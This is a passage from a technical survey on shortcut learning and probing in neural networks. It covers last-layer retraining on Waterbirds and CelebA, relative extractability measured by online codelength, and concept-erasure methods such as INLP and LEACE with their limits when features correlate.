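Fine-tuning on occupation prediction lowered compression in all the encoders, often to below the random baseline. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the output layer. Their experiment did not replace any output layers, but Orgad and colleagues' frozen-encoder results support that inference.

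Their definition of bias is harder to defend. It counts a layer as biased only if gender is more extractable from it than from the random model by a chosen margin. The ordinary occupation model that Orgad and colleagues trained would count as unbiased, because its gender extractability was 4.12 and the random model's was 5.61, even though its gap correlation was 0.76.

### Repairing a biased image classifier

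Retraining the output layer can also remove bias. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) started from ordinary image classifiers that depended on a shortcut. They froze the encoder and trained a new linear output layer on a small held-out set in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This often worked as well as the best specialised training methods.

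*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) followed with a larger comparison. One of its datasets is Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the shortcut is the background, since most waterbirds appear over water. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy. They group the test images by label and shortcut, for instance into waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and take the lowest accuracy among the groups.

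Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and Group-DRO, which trains the model to do well on the worst group, gave 90.6%. With a new output layer trained on balanced data, the ordinary model reached 91.1% and the Group-DRO model 90%. Across all datasets, including MNLI with negation as the shortcut, encoders trained with specialised methods were at most one or two points better than the ordinary encoder when both had new output layers. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that methods like Group-DRO succeed mostly by weighting existing features better in the output layer.

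So the biased models had represented the target feature all along. In Waterbirds, much of that representation existed before training on the task. A network pretrained on general photographs and never trained on the Waterbirds training set reached 88.2% accuracy with only a new output layer, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. A linear classifier could also still identify the background with about 91% accuracy in the worst group, and training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to identify.

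How much retraining improves robustness depends mostly on the group balance of the retraining data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, although earlier research had reported gains in this setting. Their experiments did not support their initial suspicion that unseen examples help because the network has not squeezed their representations together as it does with training examples.

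This finding also affects the test for superficial debiasing. If researchers retrain the output layer on a held-out set that happens to be better balanced than the original data, less bias will return, and they may mistakenly attribute this to the encoder.

### New biased output layers on debiased image models

*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, October 2026) applies Orgad and colleagues' test to image classifiers. The task is to recognise blond hair in photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The shortcut is gender, because few of the blond people are men. The first three results columns below give worst-group accuracy, and the last gives the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts whether the person is male.

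| Training | Original output layer | New layer, biased data | New layer, balanced data | Male probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 93.2% |
| Group-DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 81.3% | 92.5% |
| Group-DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 84.4% | 72.2% |

With a new output layer trained on the biased data, the Group-DRO model lost about 98% of its advantage over the ordinary model. By this measure, its debiasing was almost entirely superficial. The results with output layers trained on balanced data confirm that all three encoders represent hair colour adequately.

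The penalty in the last row is Deng and colleagues' own method. For each class, it computes the average representation of the men and of the women, and adds the squared distance between the two averages to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\lVert \mu_{c,\text{male}} - \mu_{c,\text{female}} \rVert^2}{d}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ the length of the representation. With the penalty, about half of the advantage survived the new output layer. Gender was still readable, since equal averages do not make the two distributions equal.

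Probe accuracy and resistance to retraining did not always agree. When Deng and colleagues combined the penalty with Kirichenko and colleagues' method, probe accuracy was 67.5%, lower than with Group-DRO and the penalty, but a new biased output layer reached a worst-group accuracy of only 44.4%. Confounding with the task label may partly explain the disagreement, because the probing data were not balanced within each class and a probe could use hair colour as a clue to gender.

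The protection also depended on keeping the encoder frozen. When Deng and colleagues continued ordinary training of the whole network on the biased data for 30 epochs, worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6% for Group-DRO and 44.4% for Group-DRO with the penalty. For some training methods, the penalty also made unrelated properties harder for a probe to detect. Probe accuracy for whether the person's mouth was open, for example, fell by as much as 13 points. Deng and colleagues stress that neither the new output layer nor the probe shows that the original Group-DRO classifier used gender.

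### Passing the test without losing the shortcut

A second paper from October 2026, *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues), uses encoders without retraining them. The task is to tell city cars from country cars in UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. A plain linear output layer trained on the biased data, using features from the image and text model CLIP, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%.

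Several existing methods try to remove shortcuts from such features using text descriptions of the shortcuts. They made the results worse, scoring 3% to 11% after the same kind of output layer was trained on the edited features. Two of the methods were also given the true names of both shortcuts, but reached only 18% and 21%. The two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's representation, so removing one leaves part of the other for the output layer to use. Mertia and colleagues argue that the edits also damage the target feature.

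Their own method learns a single matrix $W$ that multiplies every frozen representation. It selects pairs of training images from different classes that have very similar representations. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of the selected pairs shared at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all such pairs. Training $W$ pushes these pairs apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together. A linear output layer trained on the transformed features, still using the biased data, reached 81.2% accuracy in the worst group.

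That is a very good result on the retraining test, but it is weak evidence that the shortcuts are gone. A linear output layer with weights $a$ computes

$$a^\top (Wx) = (W^\top a)^\top x$$

so, apart from the effects of rescaling each vector and of a constant term, every decision it makes on the transformed features was already available to a linear output layer on the original ones. The target feature was in CLIP's representation from the start, and $W$ made it easier for training to find. The same equation works for the shortcuts. Unless training has made $W$ impossible to invert, a linear probe that reads the background from $x$ has an exact counterpart that reads it from $Wx$.

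Mertia and colleagues report no probe for the background or the object, so it is unknown how easily either could still be extracted. The choice of encoder made a large difference even without $W$. In single runs on the same biased data, a plain output layer reached 62.9% in the worst group with features from SigLIP, another image and text model, and 80.7% with features from DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Computing an online code for the background on all three encoders, before and after the transformation, would show whether the better results come from a shortcut that is harder to extract or a target feature that is easier to extract.

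## Whether extractability predicts which feature a model will rely on

A probe on a trained model measures what its encoder represents at that point. It is a separate question whether extractability before fine-tuning predicts which feature the model will use afterwards. If it did so reliably, people who have to train on flawed data could tell in advance when a model is likely to rely on a shortcut, and estimate how many counterexamples would prevent that.

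### Relative extractability

Lovering and colleagues start from the lawyer and judge pair. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy, yet the fine-tuned model follows word overlap. They propose that the feature a model relies on depends on how extractable the target feature is compared with the shortcut after pretraining, and on how much evidence against the shortcut the training data contain.

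Examples fall into four groups, according to whether the target feature $t$ and the shortcut $s$ are each present. The label is 1 exactly when $t$ is present.

| | Shortcut present | Shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | both | t-only |
| Target absent | s-only | neither |

The lawyer and judge pair is an s-only example. The training sets consist of "both" and "neither" examples, on which the two features agree, plus a varying share of s-only examples. The higher this share, called the s-only rate, the more evidence the training data contains against the shortcut. At a rate of zero, the two features always agree in training, so any preference for one over the other comes from the model. A high error rate on s-only test examples means the model relies on the shortcut.

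Relative extractability is the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}$$

where MDL is the online codelength. A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract. MDL(s) comes from classifiers that separate s-only from "neither" examples. For MDL(t), the classifiers separate "both" from s-only examples, because natural sentences with the target alone are often hard to construct.

Lovering and colleagues compute these codelengths by fine-tuning the whole network, including the encoder, from its starting weights for each classifier in the online code. The codelengths therefore measure how fast the model learns to detect a feature, which is closer to the behaviour they want to forecast than a linear probe's codelength on fixed vectors would be. Using a frozen probe to forecast that behaviour would need separate evidence.

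### Synthetic sequences

The first experiment used small recurrent networks without pretraining, and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of a 2.

| Target feature | MDL(t), kbits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| Begins with two equal numbers | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Contains two equal neighbours | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 397.64 | 0.001 |

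When the target was the presence of a 1, the networks made no errors once the s-only rate reached 0.001, or 200 sequences. When the target was that the first number equals the last, they kept following the shortcut even when s-only examples were a large part of the data. The other two targets fell in between. The order is clear, but the ratios jump from above 1 to 0.002, so this experiment cannot show what happens when the two features are closer in difficulty. The exact ratios also mean little, because two of the codes are longer than a uniform code would be.

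### Twenty language datasets

For natural language, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In one, the target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement but keeps the shortcut, which gives an s-only example. Other shortcuts were sentence length, tense and particular words such as "no".

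They fine-tuned T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a recurrent network with GloVe word vectors, starting from 2,000 examples and varying the s-only rate from 0 to 50%. For each dataset they recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. The table gives the rank correlation between that rate and each of two measures of extractability.

| Model | Relative extractability | MDL(t) alone |
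|---|---|---|
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| GloVe | −0.58 | 0.36 |

The negative correlations mean that a model needs fewer counterexamples when the target is easier to extract relative to the shortcut. For some pairs where the target was easier to extract, the models did not rely on the shortcut even at an s-only rate of zero, when nothing in the training data favoured the target.

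With 20 datasets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level, and GPT-2's correlation only just reaches that. The datasets are also not fully independent, because they cover only three grammatical constructions. The GloVe result is the least certain, since that network learned only 11 of the 20 targets even without a competing shortcut. When Lovering and colleagues replaced codelength with the area under the validation loss curve, GloVe's correlation dropped to near zero (0.02), while the other four stayed between −0.56 and −0.81.

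The target's codelength alone is a poor predictor, but for RoBERTa the shortcut's codelength alone predicts about as well as the ratio (−0.73 against −0.74). This gives some support to debiasing studies, which usually measure only the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues say that they have not established a causal link. A correlation is also to be expected for a more mundane reason, because MDL(t) measures how quickly the network learns to separate "both" from s-only examples, and adding s-only examples to the training set trains it to make exactly that distinction. As a stronger test, Lovering and colleagues suggest making a feature more extractable by training the model on another task first, then checking whether the model relies on that feature more.

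### Frozen probes and fine-tuned models

A LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* (2026), compares fine-tuning with frozen probes. In each contest, two features of a text agree perfectly in the training data, as when one class is Spanish code and the other is English prose. Testing on Spanish prose and English code shows which feature the classifier learned. The post reports 1,326 contests among 37 features on Qwen3-1.7B.

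A single rating per feature, similar to a chess rating, correctly predicted which feature would dominate in 92.4% of held-out pairs for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes on frozen activations. But the ratings for fine-tuning and probing were only weakly correlated, so a feature that dominates in a probe may not dominate in a fine-tuned model.

The choice of token explains part of the mismatch. The size of a feature's effect on the average activation over the whole passage had a rank correlation of 0.63 with its fine-tuning strength. When the effect was measured at the token where the model is about to answer, the correlation was 0.85. A measurement on the frozen model can therefore predict a feature's fine-tuning strength fairly well if it is taken at the right token. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted the fine-tuned model towards that feature but barely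 changed the activations on the passage, so a prediction based on extractability alone would miss this effect.

The post does not measure codelength. An AI system ran most of the post's experiments, and the author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

### Reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated the test with a reward instead of correct labels. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a separate sentiment classifier scored the result. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature and for negative text if it did not. In one task, the target was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the shortcut was "A" as the first word, so "A movie review:" was an s-only prompt, containing the shortcut but not the target.

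The six sentiment tasks had relative extractabilities from 0.19 to 5.64. The most extractable targets earned high reward on s-only prompts without any counterexamples in training. Below that, the s-only rate needed for high reward rose as the target became harder to extract:

| Relative extractability | s-only rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 0.19 | 0.5 |

Cruz and colleagues report significant positive correlations between relative extractability and reward when there were no counterexamples, but they don't give the coefficients. They calculated the correlations from six sentiment tasks and four toxicity tasks, excluding runs in which training failed on prompts with neither feature.

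The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose its target, whether the first 11 tokens contained an even number of spaces, because it is almost impossible to extract. At high s-only rates, reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Such a model earns full reward on s-only prompts without having learned the target. Models with hard targets also mostly did badly on prompts that had the target alone, so counterexamples can teach a model to drop the shortcut without teaching it the target.

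### Retrieval models

In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to dense retrievers, which turn a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by their dot product with the query. They trained 25 retrievers from 25 BERT models that differed only in random seed. They then probed the frozen document vectors for gender and occupation, using the same biographies as Orgad and colleagues.

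Retrieval training raised the compression of gender by 9–47% and of occupation by 19–38%, but the ratio of gender to occupation compression fell. The researchers cited Lovering and colleagues and inferred from this drop that the retrievers should be slightly less likely than the original BERT models to use gender as a shortcut.

Their experiments do not test that inference, because they measured no gender bias in the original models. They did examine whether gender extractability predicts retrieval quality across 24 retrievers (they excluded one outlier). The two did not correlate on two large sets of search questions. They correlated strongly on questions that specify a gender, such as "Who was the first female prime minister of Finland?", but not on questions about people that leave gender open.

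Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that retrieval quality differed between questions about women and questions about men, but the extractability of gender did not explain the difference. When they removed gender from the vectors with a linear projection, quality on gendered questions fell by 5 points, but the difference stayed the same. They suspect that it comes from the documents or the questions. The compression of gender after removal was 1.4, which they interpret as almost no information. Under the suspected unit error, a probe with no information would score 1.44, which is close to that result.

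These results are only weak evidence against Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns features that compete to predict a label during fine-tuning. But they show that a highly extractable attribute can be useful to a model without causing the bias associated with it.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a model might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability covers whatever else makes the model likely to use it, such as how easy it is to extract. The experiments set both directly, so they provide some of the causal evidence that correlations cannot.

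In their synthetic data, every input contains two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the target (which they call the core feature). The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability. To make a feature more available, they multiply its number by a larger factor before mixing it into a 100-dimensional input. To make it less available, they pass its number through random nonlinear layers. They define shortcut bias as how much more the trained model relies on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier, which uses the shortcut only as far as the data justify.

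When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. This bias grew with network depth and was small in linear models.

A theoretical analysis gives a simple condition for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If $a$ is a feature's scale and $\mu$ its average distance from zero within a class, measured before scaling, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

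$$a_s \mu_s > a_t \mu_t$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. A model therefore relies more on an 85% shortcut than on a 90% target once the shortcut's scale is more than about 1.24 times the target's. This threshold is rough because the analysis uses several approximations. Under the same analysis, a linear network has no bias towards the more available feature.

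Hermann and colleagues also changed availability in the Waterbirds images. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds on mismatched backgrounds. In these experiments, changing availability changed what the model relied on, even though the shortcut was as predictive as before.

They did not compute codelengths, so the link between availability and MDL is an inference, though a plausible one, since shrinking a feature can lengthen its online code. Rescaling representations before probing, as Whitney and colleagues did, could therefore hide a difference that matters for predicting which feature a model will rely on.

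### How the preferred feature changes with the amount of data

Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples but not the size of the dataset. Marty and colleagues argue that size matters too. In their theory, a network behaves as if it chose the rule that gives the shortest two-part code for $N$ training labels:

$$J(p, N) = L(p) + N\,\ell(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$, and $\ell(p)$ is its average loss in bits per label. A simple rule is preferred when data are scarce, because its description is short. With enough data, a more accurate rule saves more bits on the labels than its longer description adds, and it is then preferred.

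Suppose a shortcut rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, so each label takes 0.469 bits to encode. The target rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and is right 99% of the time, so each label takes 0.081 bits. Guessing needs no description but takes 1 bit per label. The table gives the total codelength in bits.

| Labels | Guessing | Shortcut | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 73 | 1,004 |
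| 1,000 | 1,000 | **519** | 1,081 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,740 | **1,808** |

The shortcut overtakes guessing at about 94 labels. The target overtakes the shortcut at

$$N^* = \frac{L(t) - L(s)}{\ell(s) - \ell(t)} = \frac{1{,}000 - 50}{0.469 - 0.081} \approx 2{,}450$$

This formula includes both factors that Lovering and colleagues studied. If counterexamples reduce the shortcut's accuracy to 80%, its loss rises to 0.722 bits and the switch happens at about 1,480 labels. If pretraining instead reduces the target's description from 1,000 bits to 200, the switch happens at about 390 labels.

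The same arithmetic suggests how BERT could keep the overlap shortcut after 392,702 training pairs. By McCoy and colleagues' count, only 2,419 of those pairs overlap fully, and 261 of these are not labeled entailment. Among the fully overlapping pairs, the entropy of the label (entailment or not) is about 0.49 bits per pair. A perfect rule for them would therefore save at most about 1,200 bits, and less if the model had already learned the negation shortcut. If the better rule takes more bits than that to describe, the theory predicts that the model will keep the shortcut. This is only an illustration, because Marty and colleagues tested small image classifiers.

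The networks' task was to classify whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one experiment, the digit always determined the correct answer, and its colour indicated the correct answer 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on the digit when they had many.

In a second experiment, more data made the networks less robust. The digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, and colour alone did not help predict it. A watermark indicated which of two colour codes applied, so colour and watermark together gave the label perfectly, but using them required memorising 100 patterns. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes but switched to the watermark with more data, which would fail in a new setting with different patterns.

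Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. To estimate each rule's description length, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data with every other feature shuffled. Such shuffling is rarely possible with natural text. Real networks also shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

### A counterexample for whole datasets

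These forecasts compare named features. A single score for everything a model has learned is a much weaker guide, as *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, May 2026) showed. The paper challenges the idea that pretraining on the dataset with more learnable structure should lead to better out-of-distribution accuracy.

Li generated two sets of token sequences. Sequences in dataset A had a highly regular background, but only 10% contained a pattern that determined the task label. Dataset B had a less regular background, and 95% of its sequences contained the pattern. Li trained a small transformer on each set and used its best validation loss as the compression score. A probe on the frozen model then predicted the task label for sequences with altered backgrounds.

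Dataset A had the better compression score with all three random seeds. Dataset B gave higher out-of-distribution accuracy with two of the seeds, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and the datasets were almost level on the third seed. When Li made the task pattern equally common in both datasets, A kept its lead in compression, but the average difference in accuracy shrank to 0.6 points. The background had produced A's high compression score but contributed almost nothing to the task.

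This result comes from three seeds on one synthetic task, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how often. Of the probes' 50,000 labelled training sequences, about 47,500 were informative in B and only about 5,000 in A, so part of B's advantage may come from the probe's training rather than from the representation.

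## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

Extractability can help predict which feature a model will learn to rely on, but it does not show which features a trained model uses. A model uses a feature if changing that feature, and nothing else, would change its predictions. Testing this requires changing the feature in the input or the representation and comparing the predictions before and after.

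### Encoded and used

Because a model can encode a feature without using it, researchers need both a probe and an intervention to tell the four combinations apart.

| Combination | Probe | Predictions after changing only the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | Beats a random encoder and the task label | Change |
| Encoded, not used | Beats a random encoder and the task label | Stay the same, although a probe confirms the change |
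| Neither encoded nor used | Linear and MLP probes do no better than the controls | Stay the same |
| Used, apparently not encoded | Fails | Change |

The last combination can't occur in the vector that the output layer receives, because a prediction can depend only on what that vector contains. A result that appears to show it means that the probe missed the feature, perhaps because the encoding is nonlinear or the researcher probed the wrong token.

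Suppose the target feature $t$ and the shortcut $s$ in the earlier two-number representation are each +1 or −1. The output layer scores entailment as $2t + w_s s$ and converts the score to a probability with the logistic function. A probe that reads the sign of $s$ is always right about the shortcut, whatever the weight $w_s$.

| Weight on $s$ | Probe accuracy for $s$ | Entailment probability, $t = 1$, $s = 1$ | Entailment probability, $t = 1$, $s = -1$ |
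|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.27 |

If the shortcut feature has a weight of zero, it has no effect on the model's output, even though the probe decodes it perfectly. With a weight of 0.5, the feature shifts the probability by ten percentage points but never changes the answer, so researchers should compare probabilities as well as answers.

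### Properties that the task does not need

Trained models often encode properties that cannot have helped them in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) selected the 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which both sentences have a past-tense main verb, so tense could not help a model distinguish entailment from contradiction. They also made one set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison models on random MNLI samples of the same size. The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing scores 50%.

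| Property | Trained on a random sample | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Probe accuracy never differed by more than 2.7 points between the two kinds of training in any of the four model types. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the same network started from random word vectors and was trained on all of MNLI, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

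Such information can also come from sources other than pretraining. Ravichander and colleagues used a synthetic task in which the label depended on whether two strings began with the same letter, and they inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect "c" with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower when the representation was small.

The experiments used word-averaging and recurrent models, not transformers. They also show that the task did not need the property, which is slightly different from testing whether each trained model responds to it. Still, they give a good reason not to conclude from a debiased model's probe score that the model uses what the probe finds.

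### Changing the shortcut in the input

The most direct test is to edit the input so that only the shortcut changes. For example, the premise might be "the lawyer followed the judge" and the hypothesis "the judge followed the lawyer". Replacing "judge" with "magistrate" in the hypothesis makes the word overlap incomplete without changing the correct label. If the model's probability of entailment falls, the cause may be the reduced overlap, but it may also be that "magistrate" is a rarer word. Replacing "judge" in both sentences introduces the same rarer word but preserves the overlap. The difference between the two edits' effects on the probability is therefore a better estimate of the effect of overlap than the result of either edit alone.

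Kumar and colleagues used such edits where they controlled the text completely. Their classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and sentence length was the shortcut. They changed the words that determined length and measured how much the classifier's probability changed. Across classifiers, this change correlated at 0.83 with their score based on accuracy on the exceptions, which requires no edited inputs.

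Many shortcuts can't be edited out of an input without changing its meaning. Deleting "not" from a hypothesis, for example, usually changes the correct label, so a changed prediction may be correct. An input edit also tests the whole network at once. It can show that the model responds to overlap, but not which layer carries the information or whether the direction that a probe found is involved.

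### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing intervenes on the representation instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erase a property from a layer's activations, run the rest of the model unchanged and see what happens to its predictions. For the erasure they use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which comes from Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, with weight vector $w$.
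2. Remove the component of every representation that lies along $w$, using the projection

$$P_w = I - \frac{w w^\top}{w^\top w}$$

3. Train a new probe on the projected representations.
4. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common value.
5. Apply all the projections to the original representations and run the rest of the model.

One projection is rarely enough, because several directions can each encode part of the information. For a property with many values, each round of projection removes several directions.

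Any damage can lower a model's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The other gives the erased property back as an extra input and retrains the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property was enough to explain the drop.

They tested BERT's final layer on predicting words that were visible in the input, which it did with about 94% accuracy.

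| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy, erased | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
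| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe on the final layer identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction, so there was no sign that the output layer relied on it. The clearest positive result was for part of speech with 12 tags. Erasing that information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by only 4.

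The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Erasing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which destroys nearly everything. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing grammatical relations and removing random directions both reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. Without the random control, that drop would have looked like strong evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

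Elazar and colleagues report no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

### LEACE and its guarantee

Removing hundreds of directions to erase one property makes the result hard to interpret. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection along the difference between two class means hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other relations between words less.

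Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when every class has the same mean representation. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score at the class mean, so if the means coincide, the average scores do too. With a convex loss, scatter around those averages cannot lower the expected loss.

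Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the property. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $x$ is the representation, $Z$ the property and $\Sigma_{XZ}$ their covariance. $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it has equal variance in every direction, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ projects onto the directions that covary with the property. For a yes-or-no property, LEACE removes at most one direction and requires no trained probe.

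The guarantee does not rule out every way of recovering the property. Suppose the dataset is balanced and the representation is a single number. That number is 0 for pairs without the property, and +2 or −2 equally often for pairs with it. Both groups have a mean of zero, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But an MLP can identify the property perfectly, and a threshold at 1 is right 75% of the time. The guarantee also holds exactly only on the data used to fit the edit.

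Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe still beat the majority baseline, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the apparent location of the information depended on the erasure method.

The estimated importance of a property also depends on the erasure method. Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the language-modelling loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that also guarantees equal means. Random erasure left the loss at 0.69. The model's performance evidently depends on something in the erased directions, but the effect measured with the older method is more than twice as large.

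A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), also favours the more precise edits. In two of its three tests, random projections did more damage than INLP, but they never did more damage than mean projection or LEACE.

### Erasure when features correlate

Precise erasure does not solve the problem of correlated features. Suppose that $s$ equals $t$ in 90% of cases and that the encoder represents only $t$. A probe for $s$ learns to predict $t$ and scores 90%. Erasing the probe's direction therefore removes $t$, the target feature, and task accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A researcher would conclude that the model had been using a shortcut that it does not encode.

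Removing a random direction as a control does not expose the error, because one random direction in 768 dimensions hardly overlaps with $t$. LEACE leads to the same error as INLP, because $t$ and $s$ have a covariance of 0.8. Giving $s$ back provides a partial warning, since accuracy would recover to only 90%. At a correlation of 99%, that warning would almost disappear.

If the encoder represents both features, different edits fail in different ways. Here the representation is $(t, s)$, and we assume the first INLP probe finds $s$ exactly. The last three columns show what remains in the first coordinate; the second is zero after every edit.

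| $t$ | $s$ | Share of data | One round of INLP | Two rounds of INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |

One round of INLP makes the right edit, but a new probe can still predict $s$ from $t$ with 90% accuracy, so the procedure continues and erases $t$ as well. LEACE leaves $t - 0.8s$. Its mean is zero for both values of $s$, as the method guarantees, and its sign still matches $t$. But the erasure can make predictions depend on $s$ when they didn't before. An output layer that ignored the shortcut and scored entailment as $2t$ now gives an entailed pair a probability of 0.60 when $s = 1$ and 0.97 when $s = -1$.

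This conflict arises whenever a task label and an attribute correlate. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no edit can then hide the attribute from linear probes both overall and within each task label while keeping any linear signal about the task. In the LEACE column, linear probes cannot recover $s$ overall but recover it perfectly among pairs with the same $t$.

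The same effect may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues. They erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, and the average gap in true-positive rates between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. With a refitted occupation classifier, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about 65% of the drop. Gender was no longer linearly decodable across the whole dataset, but it may still have been decodable within occupations, where the gap is measured.

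### Erasing a feature that the model never used

Kumar and colleagues tested this concern on classifiers that had no chance to learn to use the property, such as the contradiction detector trained without negation words. Erasing the property should not change these classifiers' predictions.

On MNLI with negation as the property, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between the label and the property except $\kappa = 0.5$, where the two are unrelated. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded in each case that the model used the property.

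Their theory describes two kinds of damage. The probe gives some weight to the task feature even when the shortcut alone would suffice, so the first projection is tilted toward the task feature and mixes the two. Further projections shrink the representation and can eventually reduce it to zero. Stopping early prevents this collapse, but the features are still mixed. In the number-word task with $\kappa = 0.8$, at the point where accuracy began to drop, changing sentence length moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

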